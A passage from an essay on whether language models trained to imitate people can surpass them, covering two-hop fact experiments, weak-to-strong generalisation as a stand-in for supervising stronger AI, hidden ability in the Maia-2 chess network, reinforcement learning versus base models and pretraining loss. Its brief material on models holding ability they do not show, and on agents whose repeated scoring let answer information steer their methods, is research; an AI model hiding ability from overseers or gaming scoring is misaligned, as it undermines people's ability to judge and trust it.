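Suppose a lawyer and a chemist are each right 90 percent of the time in their own field and 50 percent of the time in the other's, and each writes 90 percent of the text about their own field. The imitator is then right on a legal question with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.86, and the same is true for a chemistry question.

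| | Law | Chemistry | Test with half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyer | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| Chemist | 50% | 90% | 70% |
| Imitator at temperature 1 | 86% | 86% | 86% |

A positive average product is necessary for the imitator to beat both experts, but it is not sufficient. Suppose a senior lawyer is right 90 percent of the time on every kind of question, a junior is right 60 percent of the time, and the senior writes 80 percent of the text. The senior leads by 0.3 in accuracy and 0.6 in share of the text, so the average product is 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. The imitator still scores only 84 percent, below the senior's 90, because it also learns from the junior's answers. To beat both experts, the average product must exceed the difference between their scores, which here is 0.3.

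The gain depends heavily on people writing mostly about what they know. If the lawyer and the chemist each wrote only 60 percent of the text in their own field, the imitator would score 74 percent. If each wrote 90 percent of the text in the other's field, it would score 54 percent, worse than either of them. Cunningham points out that for some subjects, such as conspiracy theories, the people who write the most may well be the least accurate. When he asked GPT-4 in 2023 about the characteristics of Virgos, it listed them as if they were facts.

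Abreu and colleagues tested skill selection with their invented facts, which they divided into 5,000 clusters. Each expert knew 1 or 10 percent of the facts overall, with an accuracy $s$ that varied by cluster, and wrote down each fact with probability $\alpha s + (1-\alpha)$. An expert with an accuracy of 90 percent in one cluster and 10 percent in another wrote down 90 and 10 percent of the clusters' facts at $\alpha = 1$, and 92 and 28 percent at $\alpha = 0.8$. With enough experts, the model's accuracy was nearly perfect, even when each expert knew only about 545 of the 54,500 facts. It rose consistently with $\alpha$.

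The researchers present skill selection as a remedy for shared misconceptions, which voting cannot correct. This is plausible because people who know that Harrisburg is the capital of Pennsylvania probably write most of the text about the state's government. But the experts' errors in this experiment were again random, and the paper tests at temperature 0 by default, so voting probably contributed to the result. The increase with $\alpha$ is the clearest sign that selection also contributed.

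### Questions that no demonstrator can answer

Selection can at best match the best demonstrator on each question. With *skill generalisation*, a model can answer questions that none of the demonstrators could. In the invented world, one expert knows that Glimmerhold died in Galadron Abyss, and another knows that Morrathis Voidstrider governs Galadron Abyss. Neither can say who governs the place where Glimmerhold died. Abreu and colleagues call this a *two-hop* question because answering it takes two linked facts.

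In this experiment, each expert knew a single cluster and wrote only true statements. The researchers trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2 on six million paragraphs of single facts and up to 80,000 two-hop facts. Both halves of each two-hop fact came from the same expert's cluster, so the training data included examples of how to combine facts but not the answers to the test. The test used about 65,000 questions whose halves came from different clusters.

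| Method | Accuracy on the test |
|---|---|
| Guessing the most common answer of the right type | 20% |
| Training on all 80,000 two-hop facts | 34% |
| The same, with the single facts also rephrased in several ways | 37% |
| Writing out the middle step before answering | over 60% |

The model could recall nearly all the single facts, so it failed mostly at combining them. Rephrasing the two-hop facts made no difference, and preliminary tests suggested that a larger model would help little. Writing out the middle step helped most. A model that first names Galadron Abyss, the middle step, only has to answer two ordinary questions, each within some expert's knowledge. The researchers note that this turns skill generalisation back into skill selection.

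Nothing in the training loss forces the model to combine facts, because it could fit the two-hop examples perfectly by memorising each one. The paper's explanation is a *simplicity bias*, a tendency to settle on the simpler of two solutions that fit the data equally well. Memorising $|D|$ two-hop facts takes a table with $|D|$ entries. The alternative is a table of the $|F|$ single facts that the model consults twice, plus a fixed cost $\kappa$ for the procedure of chaining them. An ideal learner that always picks the smaller solution will combine facts when

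$$|D| > |F| + \kappa$$

and it will then answer the unseen questions correctly too.

With 80,000 two-hop facts and 54,500 single ones, the experiment met this condition unless the overhead of chaining was very large, yet accuracy reached only 34 percent. The theory also predicts a sudden change once the examples outnumber the single facts, but accuracy rose linearly with the number of examples. The bias in a real network is evidently weaker or more gradual than in the ideal learner.

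The more narrowly people specialise, the more there is to gain from combining their knowledge, but the fewer examples of combined facts their writing provides. For example, if a place appears at the end of three facts and at the start of four others, each of the three can be combined with each of the four to give twelve two-hop facts. All twelve can appear in the writing of an expert who knows all seven single facts, but none can if one expert knows only the first three and another knows only the other four.

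### Interpolation, better assumptions and tacit knowledge

Cunningham describes three more ways for an imitator to give answers that no demonstrator could. In *interpolation*, the imitator fills a gap between what different people have seen. His model treats each answer as a sum of contributions from a question's features. For example, Anna has seen a flat with a balcony and a lift sell for 300,000, and an otherwise identical one without the balcony sell for 280,000. Ben has also seen the first flat sell, and an otherwise identical one without the lift sell for 270,000. Neither can price a flat that lacks both, because Anna doesn't know what a lift is worth and Ben doesn't know what a balcony is worth. An imitator that is trained on both their records and assumes each feature adds a fixed amount will answer 280,000 + 270,000 − 300,000 = 250,000.

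If the assumption is right, the model beats even the demonstrator who comes closest on that question, which meets Cunningham's super-strong standard. But this works only because Anna and Ben recorded what they saw. Suppose they had also written down guesses for the flat with neither feature, each assuming that the unfamiliar feature adds nothing. Anna would write 280,000 and Ben 270,000. A model that averaged their guesses would answer 275,000, which is further from the truth than Ben's guess.

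The two-hop experiment is better evidence for this kind of gap-filling than Cunningham's own examples. He mentions that GPT-3 answered questions fairly well in Catalan, although only 0.02 percent of its training words were Catalan. He infers that it could tell Catalan speakers things that none of them had written. He also suggests that a model could translate between two languages even if no living person speaks both, but he knew of no confirmed case.

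An imitator might also start with better *priors*, its assumptions about which patterns are likely before it sees any data. Cunningham imagines a model trained on astronomical records that contain a cycle no astronomer has noticed. Asked where Venus will be on 16 June, the model should answer as an astronomer would, mistakes included. But if it is given the beginning of an observation dated 16 June, its prediction may follow the real cycle. He had no clear example of a language model doing this. The nearest evidence he cites is that weighted sums have outperformed expert judges, but in that case a researcher supplied the assumption.

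*Tacit knowledge* is knowledge that people use without being able to state it. An editor may recognise a good magazine cover but be unable to design one. A model that has learned to predict her verdicts could score thousands of covers and keep the best. Cunningham's evidence includes work by Stiennon and colleagues, who trained a model on people's ratings of summaries. People preferred its summaries to human-written ones 70 percent of the time. He cautions that the people who wrote the summaries may not have been aiming at what the raters rewarded. Although predicting the editor's verdicts is imitation, this mechanism mostly lies outside imitation learning as defined here, because searching for the cover with the highest predicted rating is optimisation.

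### Students that surpass the labels they copy

The ceiling argument's fourth premise is that the imitator has no knowledge except what it gets from its demonstrators. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied what happens without it. They wanted to know whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, and used a small language model to stand in for the people. They trained the small model on a task with correct labels and had it label new examples. They then trained a much larger model, which had already learned from a vast amount of text, to copy those labels. For comparison, they trained the same large model on correct labels. The measure is the share of the gap in performance that the student closes:

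$$\text{gap recovered} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{weak teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 60 percent, the student 70 and the student with correct labels 80, the gap recovered is one half.

The students nearly always beat their teachers. On 22 sets of language questions, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the performance gap between itself and a teacher at the level of GPT-2. On chess puzzles, students recovered more than 40 percent of the gap when the teacher was only slightly weaker and almost nothing when it was much weaker. They recovered about 10 percent when predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own answers, even when they contradicted the teacher's labels, raised the median recovery on the language questions from about 25 percent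 to nearly 80 percent for the widest gap between teacher and student.

The teacher's errors were systematic, so the student could not simply average them out like a careless person's slips. The student seems to have done better than its teacher because the errors were hard to copy. Larger students agreed less often with their teachers' mistakes, although they had more capacity to reproduce them. This is probably because a large model already represents something like the correct distinction, and adopting it is easier than learning the teacher's particular errors from a limited number of examples. Burns and colleagues expected the advantage to vanish with unlimited data, since the student would then copy the teacher perfectly, as in the ceiling proof. Some students did get worse during training as they learned the teacher's errors.

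Burns and colleagues point out that the student's earlier training text contained a lot of competent human work, which is a likely source of its knowledge. The experiment shows that GPT-4 surpassed the small model that labelled its examples, but not that it surpassed the people who wrote the text it was trained on.

Later work has mostly confirmed that explanation. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, repeated the experiment with 471 versions of two language models, saved throughout their training on text. Only students made from later versions beat their teachers, and their scores then levelled off, which the researchers attribute to errors in the labels. Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved for a simplified network that a weak teacher's labels can bring out a feature that the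 student's earlier training had already narrowed down to a small set of possibilities.

A student without earlier knowledge can also outperform its teacher, because it copies the teacher imperfectly. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analysed networks with no such knowledge, in which the student is wider than the teacher. In the best case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's, so reducing the teacher's error tenfold reduces the student's a hundredfold. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) considers a student with the same capacity and training method as the teacher, and attributes any advantage to the limited number of examples, which prevents the student from reproducing the teacher exactly. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*,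 found that with plentiful data the student corrects the teacher's labels early in training but can lose this gain if training goes on too long.

If most of the student's ability comes from its own knowledge, it might not need the labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, had language models label examples themselves, searching for a set of labels in which each one was easy to predict from the others and none contradicted another. One task was to judge which of two blog posts a man had written. Five human annotators were right 60 percent of the time, and the model was right 80 percent of the time, the same as when it had correct labels to learn from. The model did not show this ability when it was given the annotators' labels instead. The method also failed completely when the researchers defined good poems as those that mentioned the sun,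 because nothing in the model's training connected the two. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) also concludes that the missing supervision comes from the earlier training on text.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, has the largest reported gain. Two of the researchers spent a week tuning existing methods to predict which chatbot answers people prefer, and recovered 23 percent of the gap. A team of Claude agents then developed methods that recovered 97 percent. The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so information about the correct answers influenced which methods they chose. Several of these methods relied on the student's own judgments. One also worked on mathematics but failed on computer code, where those judgments were much poorer. Another did not measurably improve Claude Sonnet 4 when the researchers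 tried it on that model.

### Predicting the results of experiments

The best evidence that imitation alone can produce better answers than individual experts comes from neuroscience. In *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024) took 200 abstracts of recent papers and changed the findings in a copy of each, for example by turning a decrease into an increase. Asked to pick the real abstract from each pair, 15 language models averaged 81.4 percent and 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4 percent, where guessing would give 50. Among the fifth of neuroscientists who rated themselves most expert on each item, the score was 66.2 percent.

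The researchers measured which version of an abstract each model gave the higher probability per token, rather than asking it a question. This method uses only what a model learned by predicting text. Base models did better than versions of the same models with further training as chatbots, so the later training does not explain the result. The models did much worse when given only the altered sentences, which suggests that they were using the study's background and methods and not just detecting clumsy edits. The researchers found no sign that the models had memorised the abstracts.

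Luo, Sun and Love (2024), in *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge*, trained a network of GPT-2's design, with 124 million parameters, on neuroscience papers from 2002 to 2022. It scored 63 percent on the test, level with the experts, and a version with 774 million parameters outscored them. Neither model was trained on outcomes or on text from outside the field. *Beyond Human-Like Processing* (2024) reports that models trained on scientific text written backwards also excelled at the test. Scientists don't learn neuroscience from reversed text, so the result fits Cunningham's suggestion that models extract patterns under different assumptions from ours, though it doesn't show that their assumptions are better.

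Whether these models exceeded their demonstrators depends on who counts as the demonstrator. The scientists who wrote the abstracts already knew their results, so they would have scored 100 percent on their own papers. The models outperformed other experts, who also had to predict the results from the methods. They could do so because scientific papers record the results of thousands of experiments as well as what scientists believed beforehand, much as Anna and Ben recorded real prices. The models were compared with the average expert, so some individual experts may have matched them.

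More recent results are less impressive. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) asked 15 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, to predict the outcomes of 405 experiments in physics, chemistry and biology. The models scored between 14 and 26 percent, and human experts scored about 20. Many of the questions required a number or an explanation, which is much harder than choosing between two abstracts, so the scores are not comparable with those in neuroscience. The experts were also far better at judging which outcomes they could predict. Their accuracy rose from about 5 percent on the outcomes they considered least predictable to about 80 percent on those they considered most predictable, while the models' accuracy stayed near 20 percent. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) found that off-the-shelf models did no better than chance at guessing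 which of two AI research ideas would work better. These models had plenty of training beyond imitation, so such training does not guarantee good predictions either.

### Discovering new skills

Abreu and colleagues acknowledge that their framework leaves out *skill discovery*. In their two-hop experiment, some expert had written down each fact the model needed, and the training examples showed how to chain them. A mathematician who invents a new method of proof has no such examples to follow, and neither does a scientist who realises that a question needs an experiment nobody has thought of.

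## Ability a predictor may have but not show

The fifth premise of the ceiling argument is that an imitator has no ability beyond what its output shows. This is false if a model must detect a threat to predict that a beginner will overlook it, because the model could then do more than its moves show.

### Predicting text and writing it

A web page might list numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. One line reads "62,615,533, 7,907, 7,919". The writer picked two primes and multiplied them, which takes a minute or two with a pencil. A model that predicts the page from left to right gets the product first and has to find the factors. If it divides by each prime in turn, starting with 2, it finds a factor on the 999th try.

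Factoring lowers the loss. A model that knows only that the next item is a four-digit prime, and gives all 1,061 of them equal probability, has a loss of $\ln 1061 \approx 7.0$ on that item. A model that can factor has a loss near zero. An ordinary computer can still multiply 300-digit primes instantly, but no publicly known method could recover them from their product in a reasonable time. If the page gave the primes first, the model would only have to multiply.

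According to an argument much discussed since 2023, predicting what people write can take more intelligence than writing it. Scientists run an experiment before they write the results section, while a model predicting that section has to guess how the experiment came out. An essayist may revise a paragraph for days, but the model gets a fixed amount of computation to predict each token. Mistakes are also easier to make than to predict. An actor who can reproduce all of your slips has to understand you well, but need not be prone to slips herself. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has made the related claim that text is a shadow of the processes that produced it, so learning to predict the text means learning to predict those processes.

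This is compatible with the ceiling proof. In the list of primes, the correct factors follow every product, so a model can match the record but not improve on it. But the model could factor a new number, which the writer could not do given only the product. Language models could predict better than neuroscientists for a similar reason.

People draw three conclusions from the argument: that the prediction task is not capped at human level, that training will produce a model with ability above that level, and that users will be able to get the model to use that ability. The factoring example establishes only the first.

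Some critics agree that human competence does not cap a predictor's ability, but dispute what follows from that. One of them imagines a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you receive an encrypted message giving your opponent's move in advance. Perfect play would require breaking the encryption, which is harder than most of mathematics. But a player can ignore the message and pick at random, which takes no skill, and still win a third of the time. The difficulty of a perfect score therefore reveals little about a system that scores far below it. Tables of prime factors are a tiny part of the web, so a model can predict text very well overall and still fail on every one of them.

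Another critic points out that human brains also predict what they will see and hear, a task with no upper limit either, yet people still think like humans and have only human abilities. Both brains and models have limited resources. If a person makes the same error repeatedly, predicting it may take the fewest resources when the predictor reproduces the reasoning that causes it. If the errors are random, no feasible amount of intelligence will predict them. So it doesn't follow that a good predictor must think in an unhuman way or be far more capable than the people it predicts.

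Someone who wants a forecast could have a model predict the end of a news story directly, or predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the second method gives better forecasts, much of the model's ability consists of reasoning steps copied from people, and the model may have no greater predictive ability that it isn't showing. The critic who proposed this comparison expected each method to do better in some respects. The two-hop experiment, in which writing out the middle step helped most, supports the view that much of the ability consists of copied steps.

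### What a chess model represents while it plays badly

Researchers can look for hidden ability directly in chess. Maia-2 is a single network that predicts the move from the position and both players' ratings, which are grouped into 11 categories from below 1100 to 2000 and above. In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected more than a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders at the lowest rating setting and finds the best move at higher ones, defining a blunder as a move that cuts the chance of winning by more than ten percentage points. They kept the positions and the network fixed and changed only the rating.

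They first measured what the network represents at each setting. They used a program to label every position for 172 concepts that follow from the board alone, such as whether a particular piece is under threat. For each concept, they trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts the label from a weighted sum of the network's internal activity. The probes averaged 96 percent accuracy on new positions, and a typical probe's accuracy varied by about half a percentage point between settings. Probes trained at one setting also worked at the others. Maia-2 therefore represents a threat about equally well whether its next move parries the threat or ignores it.

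A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network could use it to choose a better move. Jiao and colleagues therefore retrained only the final layer, which converts internal activity into move probabilities and holds 8.2 percent of the parameters. They trained a separate version for each of 71 concepts to choose the best move, which Maia-2 already chose at its top setting. In another experiment, they amplified the features of the network's activity most associated with the relevant concept, without any retraining. As a control, they amplified randomly chosen features.

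| Change to Maia-2 | Best move found, set below 1200 | Best move found, set to 1800–1999 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.4% | 89.4% |
| Random features amplified | 16.3% | 89.4% |
| Concept's features amplified | 42.7% | 90.7% |
| Final layer retrained | 82.8% | 91.2% |

A final layer trained only on the network's activity at the highest setting still reached 80.0 percent in the lowest band. The retraining did not have to show the network what to do when imitating a beginner, because its activity already contained that information in nearly the same form as at the highest setting.

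Maia-2 already had the recovered skill. The researchers chose positions that it solves at a high rating setting, so anyone could get the same moves by changing the rating. Maia-2 also learned from strong players, and to predict them it has to represent what they respond to. A harder test of the ceiling claim would be to look for unused skill in a model trained only on beginners. The retrained layers also did worse than the original layer on positions that depended on a different concept, at every setting except the lowest. All 172 concepts are visible on the board, so the experiment doesn't cover plans several moves deep. Jiao and colleagues add that language models may work differently, and that weak output is not evidence of deliberate concealment.

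Maia-2 receives the players' ratings as input. The language model in Adam Karvonen's 2024 experiments received no ratings and learned only to predict the next character in the text of recorded games. Linear probes could still estimate the players' skill from the model's internal activity, presumably because skill helps to predict the next move. When Karvonen added the pattern that distinguishes strong players from weak ones to that activity, the model won up to 2.6 times as often. The gain was greatest in games that opened with random moves. A natural explanation is that random openings resemble weak play, so the model continued with weak moves. Neither model outplayed the best people in its training data, but a tester who saw only the weak play would have underrated both.

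### Whether reinforcement learning adds ability

The largest body of evidence about hidden ability comes from comparing base models with versions trained further on outcomes. In *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, a model writes many solutions to problems with checkable answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. Afterwards, the model solves many more problems on the first attempt. This ability came mostly from imitation if the base model already wrote the same solutions occasionally, but training on outcomes supplied some of it if the trained model solves problems the base model could not.

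Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by allowing many attempts. Their measure, *pass@k*, is the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability $p$, the chance of at least one success is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it within 256 attempts.

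The trained models solved more problems than their base models on the first attempt in mathematics, programming and problems with images, but the base models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. In one training run, first-attempt success on the training problems rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues also found that the base model gave high probability to the solutions its trained version wrote, though they checked this on only two problems. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

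Later results mostly agree. When Verma trained a 14-billion-parameter model, its first-attempt success rate rose by 2.1 points, but its success rate within 64 attempts fell from 66.7 to 63.3 percent. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small base model got wrong at temperature zero and its trained version got right. When sampled, the base model solved them 23.5 percent of the time on one attempt and solved all 29 within 64 attempts. Much of the gain from short training came from better answer formatting, although longer training also modestly improved reasoning.

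The training method partly explains this pattern. Typically, the model writes a group of solutions to each problem, and training adjusts it according to how each solution's reward $r_i$ compares with the group's average $\bar{r}$:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

where $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. If every solution fails, each reward equals the average, every $\hat{A}_i$ is zero, and the model learns nothing from the problem. With a success rate of one in a thousand and groups of eight, more than 99 percent of groups are wasted. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, got around this by first training models on a teacher's solutions to about 20 very hard problems in each of three rounds. Success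 within 256 attempts then rose by an average of 9.8 points over the base models, against a fall of 0.5 points with ordinary reinforcement learning. Since the teacher supplied the missing ideas, this is evidence for combining imitation with outcomes, and leaves open what outcomes can do alone.

Cai and colleagues cite more optimistic work in which longer, carefully controlled reinforcement learning let models solve problems that their base models could not, and other work that found better reasoning when the grading covered the steps as well as the answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) still describes the question as debated. It also cites findings that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that starting a base model's answer with a cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from reinforcement learning.

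Most of these experiments used small models and modest amounts of training, so they can't establish a limit on reinforcement learning in general. AlphaGo Zero, after all, got all its skill from the outcomes of its games. The experiments better support the narrower conclusion that a base model can often produce much better solutions than a mediocre first attempt suggests.

### Getting better answers without training

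Karan and Du looked for those solutions without using outcomes at all. As their proof about temperature showed, favouring likely tokens differs from favouring likely complete answers. They therefore aimed to sample each complete answer $x$ in proportion to $p(x)^4$, where $p(x)$ is the probability the base model gives it. Nobody can calculate this for every possible answer, so they used an approximation. The model writes a draft, picks a random point in it and rewrites everything after that point. If $x$ is the current draft and $x'$ the rewritten one, the new draft replaces the old with probability

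$$\min\left\{1,\ \frac{p(x')^4\, q(x \mid x')}{p(x)^4\, q(x' \mid x)}\right\}$$

where $q(x' \mid x)$ is the chance of proposing $x'$ from $x$. The procedure extends the answer in blocks of 192 tokens, with ten rewrites at each stage. It never checks whether an answer is right.

The results for a 7-billion-parameter model specialised in mathematics were:

| Method | Competition mathematics | Programming | Advanced science |
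|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, temperature 1 | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Base model, low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Base model, sharpened answers | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

In mathematics, sampling the base model at low temperature closes about two thirds of the gap between it and the reinforcement-trained model, and sharpening whole answers closes almost nine tenths. Sharpening whole answers also kept the answers varied. With more attempts, it continued to solve new problems until it matched the base model, whereas the trained model levelled off early.

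The comparison slightly favors sampling outside mathematics, because the reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems. Sampling also needs nearly nine times as many tokens per answer. One of the three models Karan and Du tested had already been tuned to follow instructions, so it wasn't a pure imitator. Still, sampling chose these answers without using a reward, and the gains come from the same source as those of a low-temperature chess model. The results show that the model has unused ability, but not that this ability exceeds that of the people who wrote the training text.

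### Why many attempts overstate usable skill

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is right, but a person who needs the answer has to know which attempt to believe. Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1 percent of attempts and gives the same wrong answer in 30 percent. On average, fewer than three of 256 attempts will be right, and about 77 will give that wrong answer. Pass@256 will probably count the problem as solved, but choosing the most common answer would get it wrong.

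Guessing can also earn a high score. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guesser has a 99 percent chance of being right at least once in 16 attempts. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition that several of these studies use, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a blind guesser would have about a 23 percent chance of finding the right one within 256 attempts. Yue and colleagues checked for lucky guesses by reading solutions to school mathematics problems that the base model rarely got right. For 24 of 25 such problems, at least one solution was sound. They say the measure tests a model's potential, not its practical usefulness, and concede that with enough attempts even random tokens would produce a correct solution.

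A predictor's rare successes become useful when answers are easy to check. Anyone can check a proposed factorization by multiplying the factors, and a programmer can run code against tests and discard what fails. But a fair comparison with human demonstrators would also give the humans hundreds of attempts and the same checker.

### The record of falling loss

Base models are still getting better at prediction. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published OpenAI's record of *pretraining loss*, the cross-entropy of its base models on text kept out of their training. He argues that the many methods of modern AI are mostly "harnessing" intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. The record covers 13 models since GPT-3.5 and measures their loss on code from OpenAI's own codebase. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration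 in pretraining loss*, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The probability that a model typically assigns to the correct next token had therefore been growing by about 2 percent a year and is now growing by about 17 percent. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, reports that the loss of Anthropic's models has fallen too and notes that the measure does not depend on reinforcement learning.

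The sudden change of pace may have an ordinary cause. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of delayed improvements at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, though he doubts it. Under either explanation, newer base models still predict better than old ones.

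Better prediction still does not prove skill beyond the sources. A chess model that lowers its loss by copying people more faithfully may play worse, because it also makes their mistakes more often. Loss is also averaged over every token, so a model can lower it by learning how programmers name their variables, while a large improvement in factoring would barely change it because few tokens depend on factoring. Nevertheless, Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, finds that loss has tracked perceived performance on real tasks surprisingly well.

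A model's loss can also be a poor guide to its capability. Mowshowitz observes that the loss of OpenAI's models changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and attributes the progress of those years almost entirely to later stages of training and the shift to reasoning models. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, compared 19 reasoning models with public weights. Among models with the same base-model loss, scores on a general index of capability rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best public models improved overall. In his extreme example, a model that never outputs the letter Z has infinite loss on ordinary text but could be arbitrarily capable.

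A more informative measure would count only the tokens that the writer could produce because of something the predictor cannot see, such as the factors after a product or the finding after a description of an experiment. Skilled people would predict the same tokens for comparison. The neuroscience test came close to this, and the models scored higher than the people.

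## Whether imitation can reproduce learning and discovery

A language model that predicts experimental results better than neuroscientists still has only the knowledge it gained in training. A neuroscientist uses those results to revise her ideas and plan another experiment, so she knows more a year later. To match her over a career, an imitator would have to copy how she learns as well as what she knows.

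According to a sceptical argument much debated since March 2026, imitation cannot reproduce learning in practice. Its author grants that a model can imitate Joe as he is today, and Joe after a month of studying an established branch of mathematics, because plenty of people who know that subject have written about it. But he thinks the model cannot imitate how Joe changes during the month well enough to continue the process into a subject that nobody has written about.

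### The frozen imitator

The argument starts with a program that learns the video game Breakout by trial and error. One rule chooses its next move, and another adjusts its neural network's parameters, or *weights*, after each result. The program starts with random weights and no expert to copy, and it gets better the longer it runs. Suppose an engineer records a million steps of its training, trains a transformer to predict each move, then freezes the transformer's weights and lets it play. The transformer may play as well as the program did by the end of the record. The sceptic predicts that, unlike the program, it will not keep improving over the next ten million moves.

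His first premise is that training can only find the best imitation among the functions the imitator can compute. He concedes that an ideal learner with unlimited computing power would succeed, because it could consider every possible program and would eventually settle on the Breakout program with its learning rule. Training a transformer searches a much smaller set, the functions a transformer can compute while predicting one token.

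The second premise is that the Breakout program learns by changing its weights, which the frozen imitator cannot do. The imitator would have to use its *activations*, the temporary numbers it computes as it reads, to reproduce the effect of millions of weight changes. The sceptic accepts that a transformer can mimic a few such changes. That might be enough to reproduce what a person learns in a minute, but he doubts that it could reproduce what a person learns in 20 years in a profession.

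Finally, he assumes that the only way to find out what a large learning program will know after millions of steps is to run those steps. An engineer who does so is running the learning program itself, not an imitation of it. The argument depends mostly on this premise, which the sceptic presents as a practical judgement and does not claim to prove.

He also proposes a chess version, in which AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, teaches itself chess up to a rating of 2500 and then stops. A transformer trains on every stage of that improvement, and its weights are then fixed. The sceptic is sure that the transformer could not go on to reach 3500, where its expected score against the 2500-rated AlphaZero would be 0.997 per game. A defender of imitation thinks that it could, if it were able to play about as many practice games as AlphaZero would have needed. Neither cites an experiment that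 settles the matter.

This reasoning does not depend on how the transformer got its weights. The sceptic himself says that a transformer trained on outcomes and then frozen would face the same difficulty. If he is right, the limit applies to networks that stop changing, and it affects imitators because engineers usually freeze them before use.

### A textbook on an unknown subject

The sceptic's other thought experiment concerns language models directly. In it, a model's training text contains no linear algebra, the mathematics of matrices, and nothing that grew out of it. After training, the model gets a shelf of linear algebra textbooks as input. He strongly predicts that it could not answer hard questions that the books don't answer, or develop the subject further.

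His reason is that the concepts depend on one another. An eigenvector of a matrix is a vector that the matrix only stretches or shrinks, so nobody can understand eigenvectors without knowing what it means to multiply a vector by a matrix. A sentence from the middle of the book connects one unfamiliar idea to another. The model has to interpret all of this well enough to choose a useful next token, using weights that contain no linear algebra, and then do the same for the following token with the same weights.

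A student with the same books would also find the middle chapters unreadable at first. After some weeks of study, her brain has changed and she can read them. The sceptic adds that if she could send her notes back to herself at the start of the course, they would not help much, because her earlier self would still have to learn the subject. By the same reasoning, he expects that the private notes of the mathematicians who invented matrices would not help the model either.

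He thinks existing models behave as this account predicts. Companies spend heavily on training text, and some researchers report that models fall back on familiar ideas when the work is very new. These observations fit his view, but they also fit a milder one, in which models learn from their input slowly and unreliably.

### Notes, stored activations and serial steps

Critics replied that a model can learn from what it writes. For example, it can write a note about where to look when a certain bug appears, and read it the next time that happens.

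They also questioned the contrast between weights and activations. A transformer stores activations for every token it has read, and later predictions draw on them. If the model works out what a matrix is and writes a clear explanation, the activations stored at the end of that explanation could hold the idea in compact form. Later predictions could then use it much as they use knowledge in the weights. Training on ordinary text might even teach this skill, since a model that quickly absorbs the definitions in a book's first chapter will predict the second better.

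The debate then turned to how many sequential steps of thought a transformer can take. While it processes its input, information moves only upwards through its layers. For example, layer 4 at the 72nd token can use what lower layers computed at the 12th token, but not what layer 7 computed there. A model with 100 layers can therefore build one idea on another for only about 100 steps, however long its input is.

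Writing removes this limit, because every token the model writes goes back in at the bottom layer. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, the chain can be a million steps long. The connection is narrow, however. Whatever the top layers have worked out reaches the bottom layer only through the choice of token, and one choice from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most

$$\log_2 100{,}000 \approx 17 \text{ bits}$$

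so 10,000 tokens carry about 21 kilobytes. That is enough for a long textbook chapter, but it is far less than a large network's weights can hold.

The sceptic answered that a chapter the model writes for itself is no different from a chapter in a textbook, and existing textbooks already contain good explanations. If no text can explain eigenvectors in a single pass to a network that has not been trained on matrices, then the model's own text can't either. One critic thought such a text might exist. A model could write many explanations, identify the ones it could use, and return to those. Reinforcement learning could also teach it to write explanations that suit its own early layers. That might answer the argument about frozen networks, but it would not show that imitation is enough, because the skill would come from training on outcomes.

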